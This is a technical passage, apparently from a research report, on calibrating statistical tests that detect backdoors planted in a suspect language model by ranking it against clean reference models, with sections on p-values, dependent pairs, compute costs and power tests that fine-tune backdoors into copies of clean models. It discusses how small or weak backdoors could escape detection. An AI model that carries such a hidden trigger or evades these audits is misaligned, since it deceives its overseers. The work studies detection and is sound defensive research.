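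### Where clean pairs come from

Recent chat models are the obvious source of clean pairs, since they resemble the suspect most. A simple way to organise them is to sort them into size tiers and compare them across families. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) did this with 17 language models in four tiers, which gave 56 ordered pairs. But released models differ in many ways at once, so such pairs can't show how much of a residual comes from the tokenizer and how much from the data.

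Research suites can separate the effect of chance in training from the effect of model size. The Pythia models of different sizes saw the same data in the same order, and ten seeds are available at each of five small sizes. Comparing two seeds of the same size shows how much chance contributes, and comparing two sizes shows how much size adds. Models that other organisations trained on the Pile add a different recipe, tokenizer or architecture while the training data stay the same.

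Altıntaş and colleagues trained 14 models of about 1 billion parameters that are identical except for their tokenizers. One uses the Llama 3.2 tokenizer, which Llama 3.1 also uses, and another uses Qwen3's, so this pair isolates the tokenizer gap in the running example almost exactly. However, all 14 models started from the same initial weights, which may leave them more alike than models with separate origins. The amount of training text also differs because the models trained on equal numbers of tokens, which meant 100 gigabytes of text for a tokenizer that works on single bytes and 471 gigabytes for Gemma 2's.

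A larger panel comes from Meister, Altıntaş and Bosselut (2026), in *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models*. It contains 123 models and 54 tokenizers, and in the main comparison the architecture, the corpus and the number of training tokens are fixed. Five tokenizers have repeat runs with other seeds, which supply the missing control. The auditor can estimate the tokenizer's contribution to the residual as

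$$\Delta_{\text{tok}} = \bar U_{\text{different tokenizers}} - \bar U_{\text{same tokenizer, different seeds}} .$$

Nobody seems to have calculated this. Meister and colleagues measured how well the models predict text in 31 languages, and for every language the tokenizer mattered more than the seed. The effect was largest for languages with little training data, so the auditor should match tokenizers most strictly for prompt groups in those languages. The auditor should also leave out the three of the 54 tokenizers that have known construction defects.

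### How far small research models can stand in

The models in these suites were trained on very little text by current standards. Llama 3.1 was trained on about 150 times as many tokens as the models of Altıntaş and colleagues, and about 1,600 times as many as those of Meister and colleagues. If less training makes representations noisier, two small research models will have a larger residual than two current ones. A threshold based on the research models would be too high, and the auditor would miss real backdoors.

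It would be hard to correct for the amount of training. Wu and colleagues followed two sizes of Pythia through training, and the models' next-token overlap above chance rose from 0.25 after 0.7% of training to 0.43 after 5.6%, then fell to 0.34 by the end. Depth is also hard to correct for, because the same relative depth can correspond to different stages of the computation. Three quarters of the way through Pythia's layers, the likely next tokens overlap with the final ones by about 0.45 at every size from 1.4 to 12 billion parameters. In Qwen3, this overlap falls from 0.39 at 0.6 billion parameters to 0.01 at 32 billion.

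The research models are also base models, so they lack trained refusals, which are among the largest honest differences between chat models. The research models are most useful for testing the procedure and for estimating quantities such as $\Delta_{\text{tok}}$. If replacing the tokenizer hardly changes $U$ in these models, the auditor has some reason to be less strict about vocabulary overlap when choosing chat models. The auditor should still set the threshold using chat models of roughly the suspect's size.

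### What "clean" can mean

Nobody certifies language models as free of planted behaviour, so an auditor has to assume that a model is clean, and the grounds for that assumption vary by model. Pythia's training data is public, so anyone can search it for a suspicious string, although a search won't find a trigger that nobody thinks to look for. For Llama or Mistral's models, the auditor relies on the developer's reputation and on years of public use without a reported backdoor.

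The presumption only has to hold for the prompts in the audit. If a model in the pool has a backdoor that is triggered by a string that appears in none of those prompts, its scores will be nearly the same as they would be without it.

The auditor also has to decide which behaviour counts as planted. For example, Jiralerspong and Bricken found a feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party in Qwen3-8B. If the auditor is searching for secret triggers, this feature is an ordinary difference between developers, and Qwen belongs in the pool. But if the auditor is asking whether the suspect's developer has built in political bias, a pool containing Qwen would make such bias look normal.

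A contaminated model does more damage than its share of the pool suggests, because it appears in many pairs. Seven models form 42 ordered pairs. In the earlier illustration, clean pairs score between 0.24 and 0.30 on the chemistry prompts and the suspect scores 0.40. The suspect has the highest of 43 scores, including its own, so its p-value is about $1/43$, or 0.02. Suppose one of the seven models has a chemistry backdoor and scores 0.45 whenever it takes the suspect's place, which happens in six pairs. The suspect drops to seventh and its p-value rises to $7/43$, or 0.16. These p-values are rough because the pairs share models, which is also a problem for the threshold calculation, but the suspect's score clearly no longer stands out from the null distribution.

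*Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (Bashari, Sesia and Romano, 2025) studies the same problem in ordinary outlier detection. In six image datasets where 5% of the supposedly normal examples were outliers, a test designed for a 1% false alarm rate had a rate of only 0.4%. With a fully clean reference set, it would have detected almost twice as many outliers.

Deleting the highest scores without checking them raises the false alarm rate, because some of them belong to normal examples. When Bashari and colleagues deleted the top 5% this way, the rate rose to 3.6%. Inspecting the 50 highest-scoring examples and removing only the confirmed outliers recovered most of the lost detections and kept false alarms below 1%.

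An auditor can follow the same rule, although inspecting a language model takes far longer than labelling an image. A contaminated model should score high against every reference, so the auditor knows which model to investigate first. But a clean model that is merely unusual also scores high against every reference. The suspect model should therefore stay in the pool unless the investigation finds a planted behaviour, and the auditor can report the result with and without that model.

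Contamination makes the test more cautious only if the contaminated scores are mostly high. Pairs that are too closely related have low scores, which lower the threshold and make the test less cautious. A clean suspect is therefore more likely to be wrongly flagged if the pool contains a disguised relative of Llama than if it contains a backdoored model.

### Six candidates for one suspect

In the running example, the suspect has Qwen3-8B's dimensions, and each candidate would replace the suspect in the pair with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Most of the figures come from the model lists in Wu et al. and Maiorca et al.

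| Candidate | Parameters | Layers | Vocabulary | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 8 billion | 36 | 152,000 | accept after a test of origin |
| Ministral-8B-Instruct | 8 billion | 36 | 131,000 | accept |
| InternLM2.5-7B-chat | 7 billion | 32 | 92,000 | accept |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 8 billion | 32 | 128,000 | reject |
| Pythia-6.9B | 7 billion | 32 | 50,000 | reject |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 21.5 billion | 24 | 200,000 | reject |

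Qwen3-8B matches the suspect in every measurable respect, so the suspect may descend from it. The auditor should first use the independence tests of Zhu and colleagues to check for a common origin. If the tests find none, Qwen3-8B is the best stand-in available, except in an audit for political bias.

Mistral's Ministral has the same number of layers as the suspect and uses its own tokenizer. Its raw next-token overlap with DeepSeek's Llama-based model is 0.23, about average for unrelated models, so a hidden connection to Llama is unlikely.

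InternLM, from a Shanghai laboratory, has a smaller vocabulary and the same number of layers as Llama, so its specifications make it a weaker match. Its advantage is its training data. Wu and colleagues compared several chat models' first tokens with those of DeepSeek-V3, another Chinese model. InternLM's first token matched on 85% of prompts, Qwen3-8B's on 86% and Llama's on 69%. InternLM therefore probably differs from Llama in some of the same ways as a model like Qwen does. The auditor should still check the one-to-one share of tokens for each prompt group, and drop InternLM from groups where its share is far from the suspect's.

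The DeepSeek model is a poor choice for a clean pair, even though it is the right size and comes from another developer. DeepSeek built it from Llama-3.1-8B, so it shares the reference model's ancestry and tokenizer. Of 33 candidates, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had the next-token predictions that overlapped most with the DeepSeek model's. Including the DeepSeek model would lower the threshold and cause false alarms.

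Pythia-6.9B has a suitable size and public training data, but it is a base model from 2023. On chemistry prompts, the comparison would mix ordinary differences with the effect of one model refusing while Pythia does not. The auditor can still use Pythia to test the procedure.

GPT-OSS-20B is a mixture-of-experts model with more than twice as many parameters as the suspect but a smaller width. It would suit an audit of a larger mixture-of-experts model.

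Llama and the three accepted models form twelve ordered pairs, but Llama is the reference in only three of them. The auditor will need a longer list of candidates.

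## Turning clean pairs into a threshold

The number of clean models the auditor needs depends on the false alarm rate they can accept and on how they pair the models. In the simplest design, Llama is always the reference. With the settings frozen, the auditor fits a map from Llama to the suspect and another from Llama to each of $n$ clean models. This gives a score $T_0$ for the suspect and scores $T_1, \dots, T_n$ for the clean models, for example their residuals $U(g)$ on the same prompt group.

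### Ranking the suspect among clean models

The scores are exchangeable if relabelling the models would not change the scores' joint probability distribution. Exchangeable scores don't have to be independent. A peculiarity of Llama can raise all of them together, but it affects the suspect and the clean models alike. If a clean suspect would be exchangeable with the clean models, it is equally likely to take any place in the ranking (leaving ties aside). Its place gives the p-value:

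$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{i : T_i \ge T_0\}}{n+1} .$$

The 1 in the numerator counts the suspect itself. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021) use this formula in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* to test whether a new data point is an outlier, but they treat low scores as suspicious. A clean suspect ranks among the $k$ highest with probability $k/(n+1)$, so its p-value is at most $\alpha$ with probability at most $\alpha$.

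The smallest possible value is $1/(n+1)$, which the suspect gets by scoring higher than every clean model. To reach a significance level $\alpha$, the auditor therefore needs

$$\frac{1}{n+1} \le \alpha, \qquad\text{or}\qquad n \ge \frac{1}{\alpha} - 1 .$$

A test at the 0.05 level needs at least 19 clean models, and one at the 0.01 level needs 99. With only the three stand-ins from the previous section, the p-value can't fall below 1/4.

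These numbers assume that the clean models are no more closely related to each other than to the suspect. Suppose the 19 models came from six developers, and all models from one developer got the same score. A clean suspect from a seventh developer would then score highest one time in seven, not one time in 20. Models from the same developer aren't identical in practice, but it is still better to take one model from each developer. Finding 19 suitable developers may be hard.

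The guarantee also requires a scoring rule that doesn't depend on the models being compared, as *ConfHit* (2026) notes for the same p-value. This is another reason to fix the settings in advance.

The closest tested precedent concerns image classifiers. In *CBD*, Xiang, Xiong and Li (2023) trained up to 100 clean classifiers with the suspect's architecture and ranked the suspect among them by how strongly one class dominated each classifier's predictions on images with added random noise. A backdoor tends to increase this dominance because it enlarges the region of inputs that lead to its target class. On three datasets, the method detected 77% of backdoored classifiers on average and raised no false alarms.

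Their formula leaves out the 1 that counts the suspect, so the p-value can be zero. With 100 clean models this hardly matters, since a nominal 5% test has a false alarm rate of at most 6/101, or 5.9%. With 19, the formula would also flag a suspect that ranked second, and the rate would be 2/20, or 10%.

Xiang and colleagues could train their own clean models, but only on little data, and those models scored higher than properly trained clean classifiers. This made the threshold too high, and small research models would cause the same problem for the auditor. Xiang and colleagues tried to correct it by discarding the top 20% of the clean scores. This raised the detection rate to 89%, but by their analysis it allows a false alarm rate of about 24% when there are many clean models. The measured false alarm rate was 25% on one dataset and zero on the other two.

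Other backdoor detectors apply the same statistics to inputs rather than models. *RPP* (2026) looks for poisoned training examples, and *IDEA* (2026) checks each step of an agent that operates a graphical interface. Both set their thresholds with clean examples, and *RPP* bounds the false alarm rate by $\alpha + 1/(n+1)$, where $n$ is the number of clean examples. Thousands of clean prompts could show that one prompt is unusual for the suspect model, but showing that the suspect is unusual among models requires comparing it with other models.

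A valid p-value controls the false alarm rate only on average over possible sets of clean examples. Bates and colleagues point out that the rate for one particular set can be higher than the nominal rate. Suppose the auditor flags any suspect that scores above all 19 clean models. The false alarm rate averages 5%, but it exceeds 10% if none of the 19 falls in the top 10% of the clean population, which has probability $0.9^{19}$, or 13.5%, for independent draws. With 99 clean models and a threshold at the fifth-highest score, the average is still 5%, but the probability of exceeding 10% falls to about 2.5%.

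### Twelve models and 66 pairs

Suitable models are scarce, but comparing them all with each other can make the p-value too low, because the scores of those pairs are not exchangeable with the suspect's. Twelve models form $12 \times 11 / 2 = 66$ pairs, and with $n = 66$ the formula could give a p-value as low as 1/67, or 0.015. But if, in an extreme case, the score depended only on the model in the suspect's place, the 66 pairs would contain at most 12 different values, and a clean suspect would beat them all at least one time in 13.

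Economists have the same problem with trade data. *Dyadic Regression* (Graham, 2019) gives the example of Japan's exports to Korea and to the United States, which vary together because anything that affects Japanese exporters affects both. Treating such pairs as independent usually makes standard errors too small, which produces too many false positives.

A simple model shows how much information the 66 pairs contain. Write the score of models $i$ and $j$ as

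$$T_{ij} = \mu + a_i + a_j + e_{ij},$$

where $a_i$ is the contribution of model $i$ to all of its pairs and $e_{ij}$ is peculiar to one pair. If their variances are $\sigma_a^2$ and $\sigma_e^2$, a single score has variance $2\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_e^2$, and the mean of all 66 has variance

$$\frac{4\sigma_a^2}{12} + \frac{\sigma_e^2}{66} .$$

When the two variances are equal, the mean of the 66 pair scores is as uncertain as the mean of $3/(4/12 + 1/66) \approx 8.6$ independent scores. This number would be 6 if there were no pair-specific effects. It would be 66 only if there were no model effects, which is implausible.

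*Conformal Prediction for Dyadic Regression Under Complex Missingness* (Lunde, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives a valid way to use all the pairs. It assumes joint exchangeability, meaning that renumbering the models leaves the distribution of the whole table of pair scores unchanged. Under this assumption, it proves that the rank of one pair among all pairs gives a valid p-value, and so does its rank among the pairs that share one of its members. The second result covers the design with a fixed reference.

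In the first result, "all pairs" includes the suspect's pairs with every other model, which can weaken the auditor's test. Twelve clean models and the suspect form 78 pairs, 12 of which contain the suspect. If a backdoor makes the differences in those 12 pairs larger than all the others, the suspect's pair with Llama could rank anywhere from 1st to 12th, so its p-value lies between 1/78 and 12/78. The average is 0.083, slightly worse than the 1/13, or 0.077, that 12 clean models would give with a fixed reference.

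Wu and colleagues accounted for this dependence when they compared 32 models, which form 496 pairs. To test whether related models are more similar, they shuffled the family labels among models rather than among pairs, which kept all pairs containing the same model together. They also caution that the scores of related and unrelated pairs overlap, so their averages are reference ranges for the whole pool, not thresholds for judging one pair.

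### A threshold from eight clean models

Suppose the auditor has found only eight suitable clean models (all numbers here are illustrative). On one prompt group, their residuals are 0.21, 0.24, 0.19, 0.26, 0.22, 0.25, 0.20 and 0.23, with a mean of 0.225 and a standard deviation of 0.0245. The suspect model's residual is 0.27, higher than all eight.

The naive threshold is the mean plus 1.645 standard deviations, which cuts off the top 5% of a normal distribution:

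$$0.225 + 1.645 \times 0.0245 = 0.265 .$$

The suspect exceeds it. But this calculation treats the mean and standard deviation of eight models as if they were those of all clean models. A prediction limit allows for the uncertainty in both. The formula in NIST's *Prediction Limits*, in its one-sided form for a single new observation, is

$$\bar T + t_{0.95,\,n-1}\; s\, \sqrt{1 + \tfrac{1}{n}} .$$

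Here $t_{0.95,\,n-1}$ comes from Student's t distribution, which has heavier tails than the normal distribution when the sample is small. For $n = 8$ it is 1.895, and the limit is

$$0.225 + 1.895 \times 0.0245 \times 1.061 = 0.274 .$$

The suspect falls just short of this limit. Its rank p-value is 1/9, because it has the highest of nine scores.

| Method | Threshold at 0.05 | p-value for 0.27 |
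|---|---|---|
| Normal distribution, mean and spread taken as known | 0.265 | 0.03 |
| Small-sample prediction limit | 0.274 | 0.06 |
| Rank | none with eight models | 0.11 |

If clean residuals follow a normal distribution, the naive threshold flags about 8% of clean suspects instead of 5%. Neuropsychologists encounter the same error when they compare one patient with a few healthy people. *A taste for words and sounds*, a study of one person with synaesthesia, uses a t-test equivalent to the prediction limit and warns that ordinary z-scores exaggerate how abnormal a case is when there are fewer than 50 controls.

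The prediction limit is also sensitive to skew. *Single case-control design for the study of the neuropsychological deficits and dissociations* notes that skewed scores considerably raise the risk of false positives with 20 controls or fewer. The residuals could well be skewed, since a few clean models may be unusually far from Llama, and eight values are too few to tell whether they are.

The auditor can report both p-values, because they have different weaknesses. If the suspect scored 0.40, its rank p-value would still be 1/9, while the t-test would give about 0.0001. The score would clearly be unusual, but the exact t-test p-value would depend on the far tail of a distribution that the auditor has sampled only eight times. The rank p-value doesn't assume a shape for that tail, but it needs more clean models to go below 1/9.

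### Adjusting for imperfect matches

Few clean models will match the suspect's gap exactly. If the residual grows with some part of the gap, the auditor can estimate this relation from the clean models and predict what a clean suspect would score. With $g_i$ now standing for one measure of model $i$'s gap from Llama, the regression is

$$T_i = \beta_0 + \beta_1 g_i + \varepsilon_i ,$$

and the upper 95% prediction limit for a suspect with gap $g_0$ is

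$$\hat\beta_0 + \hat\beta_1 g_0 + t_{0.95,\,n-2}\; s\, \sqrt{1 + \frac{1}{n} + \frac{(g_0 - \bar g)^2}{\sum_i (g_i - \bar g)^2}} ,$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation of the errors around the line. The last term under the root grows as the suspect's gap moves away from the average gap of the clean models.

In the example, the gap is the share of aligned windows whose tokens don't match one to one. The eight clean models, in the order of the residuals above, have shares of 0.12, 0.22, 0.10, 0.24, 0.18, 0.20, 0.14 and 0.16. The line has a slope of 0.46, and the errors around it have a standard deviation of about 0.01.

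| Suspect's gap | Expected residual | 95% limit | Suspect at 0.27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.17 | 0.225 | 0.245 | above |
| 0.24 | 0.258 | 0.280 | below |
| 0.40 | 0.332 | 0.371 | below |

A residual of 0.27 is suspicious if the suspect's tokens match Llama's about as well as the average clean model's do, and ordinary if they match as badly as the worst clean model's. The last row is an extrapolation, because no clean model has a gap above 0.24. The margin above the line nearly doubles there, from 0.020 to 0.039, but it covers only uncertainty about the slope and still assumes that the relationship stays linear. If the tokenizer's effect levelled off at a residual of 0.26, a backdoor that added another 0.10 would stay below the limit. For a suspect outside the range of the clean models, the auditor should look for more distant clean models or report that no calibrated threshold exists.

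Each added predictor uses up a degree of freedom, which raises the multiplier $t$. With eight models, a line with one measure of the gap leaves six degrees of freedom, and $t$ is 1.94. Using one measure for each of the six kinds of mismatch in the previous section would leave one degree of freedom and raise $t$ to 6.31. The auditor will have a few dozen models at most, which is enough for one or two measures. These should be chosen in advance and not computed from the suspect's activations, which planted behaviour could affect.

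Pairs of clean models without Llama can help to estimate the slope, but the auditor has to account for the models they share. Aronow, Samii and Assenova (2013), in *Cluster-Robust Variance Estimation for Dyadic Data*, simulated almost exactly this regression, with the difference between two units as the predictor and an effect of each unit in the error. Ordinary standard errors, they found, "grossly understate the variability" of the estimates. Their corrected variance adds a term for every two pairs $d$ and $d'$ with a common member:

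$$\hat V = (X^\top X)^{-1} \Big( \sum_{d} \sum_{d' \cap d \ne \emptyset} x_d x_{d'}^\top\, \hat\varepsilon_d\, \hat\varepsilon_{d'} \Big) (X^\top X)^{-1} .$$

Here $x_d$ contains the predictors for pair $d$, $X$ stacks them for all pairs, and $\hat\varepsilon_d$ is the fitted line's error for pair $d$. The correction was reliable with roughly 50 to 100 units, more than most auditors will have. With 20 models, a safer check is to leave out one model at a time, along with all its pairs, refit the line and see how much the slope changes.

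Weighting the clean models is another option, and *ConfHit* points to versions of the rank p-value that do this. Models with a gap like the suspect's count for more:

$$p = \frac{w_0 + \sum_{i : T_i \ge T_0} w_i}{w_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i} .$$

The weights should reflect how much more common each gap is among clean suspects than in the auditor's pool, but the auditor can't estimate this from one suspect. Weighting also raises the smallest possible p-value, which is 3/22, or 0.14, if the suspect's own weight is 3 and 19 clean models have an average weight of 1.

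### The largest deviation across prompt groups

So far the threshold applies to one prompt group, but an auditor who doesn't know the trigger has to test hundreds, such as the 518 groups of Haselhorst and colleagues. With a separate test at 0.05 for each group, false alarms pile up. The Bonferroni correction divides the level by the number of tests, which gives $0.05/518 \approx 0.0001$ for each group. A rank p-value can only get that low with at least

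$$\frac{518}{0.05} - 1 = 10{,}359$$

clean models, far more than anyone could find.

A single test of the largest deviation needs only 19 clean models. Some groups are hard for every model, so the auditor can't use raw residuals and first corrects each group's residual using the mean and spread of the clean models' residuals on that group. The table shows three groups for a suspect model and 19 clean models, again with illustrative numbers.

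| Prompt group | Suspect | Clean mean | Clean standard deviation | Deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare numbers | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.05 | 0.6 |
| Chinese politics | 0.46 | 0.38 | 0.06 | 1.3 |
| Chemical synthesis | 0.40 | 0.27 | 0.02 | 6.3 |

Bare numbers have the highest residual of the three, but this is unremarkable because clean models score almost as high on them. Chemical synthesis has the lowest residual but stands out most from the clean models.

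Neuroscientists use a similar method called normative modelling. *Using Extreme Value Statistics to Reconceptualize Psychopathology as Extreme Deviations* compares it to the growth charts that show how height varies among children of the same age and sex. Normative modelling can compare a person with a reference group on thousands of brain measurements, each with its own expected value and spread. The auditor can combine this method with the regression by fitting a separate line for each prompt group. The results depend heavily on the reference group, and *From early to contemporary normative modeling* warns that a poorly chosen one introduces systematic bias.

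The largest of 518 deviations will be high even for a clean suspect, so the auditor has to know how high it usually gets. They can find out by treating each clean model as the suspect in turn. For each model $i$ from 0 to $n$, the auditor computes the mean $m_{-i}(g)$ and standard deviation $s_{-i}(g)$ of the other $n$ models on group $g$, and then

$$z_i(g) = \frac{U_i(g) - m_{-i}(g)}{s_{-i}(g)\sqrt{1 + 1/n}}, \qquad M_i = \max_g z_i(g) .$$

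The p-value is the rank of the suspect's maximum among all the maxima:

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{i \ge 1 : M_i \ge M_0\}}{n+1} .$$

When a clean model takes the suspect's place, the real suspect joins the other models. This treats all $n+1$ models the same way, so their maxima are exchangeable if the real suspect is clean. The groups can depend on each other in any way, because each maximum is taken over the same 518 groups. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* uses the same principle to calibrate its search over layers.

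More clean models also make the test more sensitive, because they give better estimates of each group's mean and spread. If the groups were independent and the residuals normal, a clean suspect's largest deviation would exceed about 7 in 5% of audits with eight clean models. That threshold would fall to about 4.6 with 19 clean models, and to 3.7 if the auditor knew the true means and spreads. The chemistry deviation of 6.3 would therefore be significant at the 5% level with 19 clean models but not with eight.

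With few models, some group will have a very small spread by chance, so even a tiny difference in that group will produce a large deviation. Setting a minimum spread for all groups in advance prevents this. *Understanding Heterogeneity in Clinical Cohorts Using Normative Models* reduces the influence of single outliers by taking a trimmed mean of the top 1% of deviations for each person. With 518 groups, the top 1% would be about five deviations. The trimmed mean is more stable than the maximum, but it would dilute the effect of a backdoor that affects a single group.

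A suspect can also be somewhat further from Llama on every prompt without standing out on any. The auditor can cover this case by adding the average over all prompts as a 519th group, without changing the number of clean models.

Testing several suspects against the same clean models makes their p-values dependent, because an unlucky set of clean models affects every result. Bates and colleagues show that two such p-values have a correlation of $1/(n+2)$ when both suspects are clean. With 19 clean models the correlation is only about 0.05, but its effect grows with the number of suspects. In large samples, Fisher's method, which combines p-values to test whether all the suspects are clean, can have a false alarm rate of 20.5% instead of 5% when there are three times as many suspects as clean models. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the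 flagged suspects, remains valid. With ten suspects and 19 clean models, however, it could flag any of them at the 5% level only if all ten scored above every clean model.

### The feature statistic and the computing cost

The same steps work for the exclusive-feature score $E(g)$. The auditor trains crosscoders for Llama with the suspect and with each clean model, corrects $E(g)$ by group and ranks the largest deviation. If three seeds are needed, the score for every pair, including the suspect's, is the average of its three runs. When seeds cause as much variance as the models do, they inflate the standard deviation between pairs by 41% with one run per pair and by 15% with the average of three. Since $E(g)$ is usually close to zero, its distribution may be skewed, so ranks are safer than prediction limits.

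If the auditor tests $U$ and $E$ separately at 0.05, a clean suspect has up to a 10% chance of failing at least one test. Using the largest deviation across both statistics requires only one test, so the minimum stays at 19 clean models.

The features are by far the more expensive part. At the rates of Jiralerspong and Bricken, each pair takes about 72 GPU-hours for collecting activations and 24 more for each crosscoder. For 19 clean pairs with three seeds each, this comes to

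$$19 \times (72 + 3 \times 24) = 2{,}736$$

The suspect adds 144 GPU-hours. Running all 66 pairs of 12 models would take 9,504 GPU-hours and would still not be enough for a valid test at 0.05. A test at 0.01, with 99 clean models, would take 14,256 GPU-hours.

Llama is the fixed reference in every comparison, so the auditor can compute its activations once and store them for every token, before alignment. The activations for 100 million tokens take up about 0.8 terabytes at 16 bits per number. If the two models in a pair account for equal shares of the collection time, reusing Llama's activations nearly halves the total. The auditor can also skip the automated descriptions of features for the clean pairs, because $E(g)$ doesn't use them. Jiralerspong and Bricken needed about 500,000 queries to Claude for these descriptions in each experiment.

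The residual needs far less text than a crosscoder. Ognev and colleagues fitted their maps on 1.7 million positions, compared with 100 million for a crosscoder. If collection time is proportional to the amount of text, the residual needs little more than one GPU-hour per pair, or about 120 GPU-hours for 99 clean models, before scoring the prompts. An auditor using the residual will therefore run out of suitable clean models long before running out of compute.

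## Testing what the calibrated comparison can detect

A threshold can fail by flagging clean models too often or by missing models with planted behaviour. Before looking at the suspect's scores, the auditor can estimate the first error rate on clean models left out of the calibration, and the second on copies of clean models after planting a behaviour in them.

### False alarms on clean models

An auditor can check the calibration by treating each of the 19 clean models in turn as the suspect, calibrating on the other 18 and counting the false alarms. This count is useless for the rank test, which flags only the model with the highest score. Exactly one of the 19 models has that score, so the test always produces one false alarm, however poorly these models represent a clean suspect. The count is more informative for the prediction limit and the regression line, because any number of clean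 models could lie above them.

A better test leaves out all models from one developer, or all models with one kind of gap, and checks whether a threshold set on the rest still holds. The closest published test is in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026). The method takes the difference between the weights of a fine-tuned model and a reference, and measures how strongly this difference acts on each token in the vocabulary. The raw scores of two unrelated clean fine-tunes correlated at 0.78, so Khilar standardises each token's score using pairs of clean fine-tunes, much as the auditor corrects each prompt group. The threshold is the highest score among clean models used in neither the null distribution nor the reference.

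This worked as long as all the models had the same training recipe. But in a later run, two of six clean models, both trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate, crossed the threshold. When Khilar rescaled every model's weight changes to a typical size, neither crossed it, and the method still detected every backdoored model in that run. These models had at most half a billion parameters, and each suspect shared a base model with its reference. A different learning rate is a small mismatch compared with a different developer and tokenizer, so a threshold for Llama and the suspect could fail just as easily.

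*SpecGuard* (2026) compares a model with a different, usually smaller one. In speculative decoding, a draft model proposes tokens and the main model accepts or rejects them. A triggered backdoor should lead to more rejections. The main source of false alarms was ordinary queries with low acceptance, including those with short answers and those on subjects where the two models differ. Across 1,200 clean queries, acceptance correlated with answer length at 0.53. A fixed threshold can therefore fail when the mix of queries changes, so an auditor who replaces the prompt pool has to score the clean models again.

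A few clean models can't establish a low false alarm rate. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), Microsoft's *Trigger in the Haystack* scanner detected 36 of 41 poisoned models and flagged none of 13 clean ones. If the scanner flagged a fifth of all clean models, it would still have about a 5% chance of passing 13 in a row. In general, zero alarms among $m$ independent clean models are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a rate as high as

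$$1 - 0.05^{1/m},$$

which is 21% for 13 models and 39% for Khilar's six. To show that the rate is below 5%, an auditor would need 59 clean models without a single alarm. Few auditors will have that many left over after calibration, so they mostly have to rely on the assumption that the clean models are exchangeable with a clean suspect. A held-out test can expose a bad violation of that assumption but can't prove that it holds.

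### Comparing a model with itself

A check that takes fewer resources is to compare a model with itself, which should reveal no differences. Google DeepMind's *Building and evaluating model diffing agents* describes this check for AI agents that question two models and report differences in their behaviour. The researchers found that the agents' false positive rate on identical models was generally low, and they expected that further work could lower it.

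The auditor can do the same with the residual by fitting a map from Llama to Llama. The best map is then the identity, so $U$ should be close to zero. If it isn't, the procedure has an error, such as token positions that are off by one. A group on a rare subject may still get a noticeable score because of the ridge penalty. Since the models are identical, that score can't come from the tokenizer or from benign differences, so the auditor can use this run to identify groups that need more fitting text.

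Rotating the residual stream of one copy makes the check harder to pass. The two copies still behave identically, but any step that relies on them sharing axes will now produce a difference. For identical copies, the exclusive-feature score $E$ measures how much variance an exclusive partition explains when nothing is exclusive.

A procedure that fails this check is broken, but one that passes could still raise false alarms when the models come from different developers.

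### Planting a behaviour in clean models

To measure power, the auditor fine-tunes copies of clean models to plant a known behaviour in them, then treats each copy as the suspect. The auditor has to remove the clean original from the calibration set, because that set contains no near-copy of the real suspect. In the running example, the auditor could plant a backdoor in a copy of Ministral and compare it first with Ministral, then with another Mistral model, then with Llama. The share of copies that cross the threshold at each step shows how quickly power falls as the compared models become less alike.

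Fine-tuning usually changes more than the intended behaviour. Google DeepMind used agents to compare the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 with a version that other researchers had trained to assume the user is female. The agents missed the planted assumption but found several other differences, such as shorter answers with less formatting, which seemed real on spot checks. If the residual picked up side effects like these, the auditor could mistake them for a successful detection.

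The matched controls of Petrowitsch and colleagues solve this problem. The auditor can build them in a power test because the auditor chose the trigger. The auditor can train a second copy on the same prompts with normal answers, and count a detection only if the backdoored copy crosses the threshold and its control does not.

The planted behaviours should also vary in strength. The backdoor made up 20% to 50% of the fine-tuning examples in the experiments of Petrowitsch and colleagues, 12.5% in Khilar's, and about 5% for the backdoors that Haselhorst and colleagues trained. A real attacker might hide a much smaller share in a large and otherwise legitimate fine-tune, and Petrowitsch and colleagues caution that they did not test their methods on this case. One result for weak backdoors is encouraging. In the Harry Potter model, the score of a related prompt group entered the top 5% within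 the first few dozen training steps, while the backdoor still misfired on many prompts.

The detection rate also depends on the trigger. Google DeepMind used conditions that all 50 of its starting prompts met, such as being written in English, and one that none of them met, containing spelling errors. The agents were generally better at identifying the behaviour than at working out when it occurred. For the residual, the distinction between triggers that are topics and triggers that are exact strings probably matters most, since ordinary prompts can come close to a topic but not to an arbitrary string. A combined detection rate would hide this difference, so the auditor should report a separate rate for each.

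Calibration can reduce the power to detect a backdoor. Khilar tried dividing the score at each layer by the highest score a clean model produced at that layer. A word from the trigger had ranked first for all eight ordinary backdoors in one set, but after the division it ranked first for only three. The clean scores were highest in the same layers where the trigger was strongest, so the division removed much of the signal. The clean scores also differed by a factor of two to three between two clean models. Dividing a prompt group's deviation by the clean models' spread carries the same risk. Clean chat models probably vary a lot on harmful requests, which is also where a jailbreak backdoor would have its effect.

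Detection rates estimated from a few copies are also imprecise. If the auditor detects eight of ten planted behaviours, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from 44% to 97%, and it is wider if several copies come from the same original.

### Why an average over all prompts fails

The simplest statistic is the average residual over all prompts. Suppose that a planted behaviour multiplies the residual by $m$ on a share $q$ of the prompts and leaves the others unchanged. If the average was $\bar U$ before, it becomes

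$$(1-q)\,\bar U + q\,m\,\bar U = \bar U\,\big(1 + q(m-1)\big).$$

A fivefold increase on 0.1% of prompts raises the average by $0.001 \times 4$, or 0.4%. The eight illustrative clean models from the previous section have a standard deviation of about 11% of their mean, which is 27 times as much. Using more prompts would not reduce this variation between models.

If the suspect would otherwise score the clean average of 0.225, its score has to rise by 22% to reach the prediction limit of 0.274. To cause that rise, the behaviour would have to affect about 5.5% of prompts at the same strength, or multiply the residual by about 220 on 0.1% of prompts. Neither is plausible for a behaviour that its developer wants to hide.

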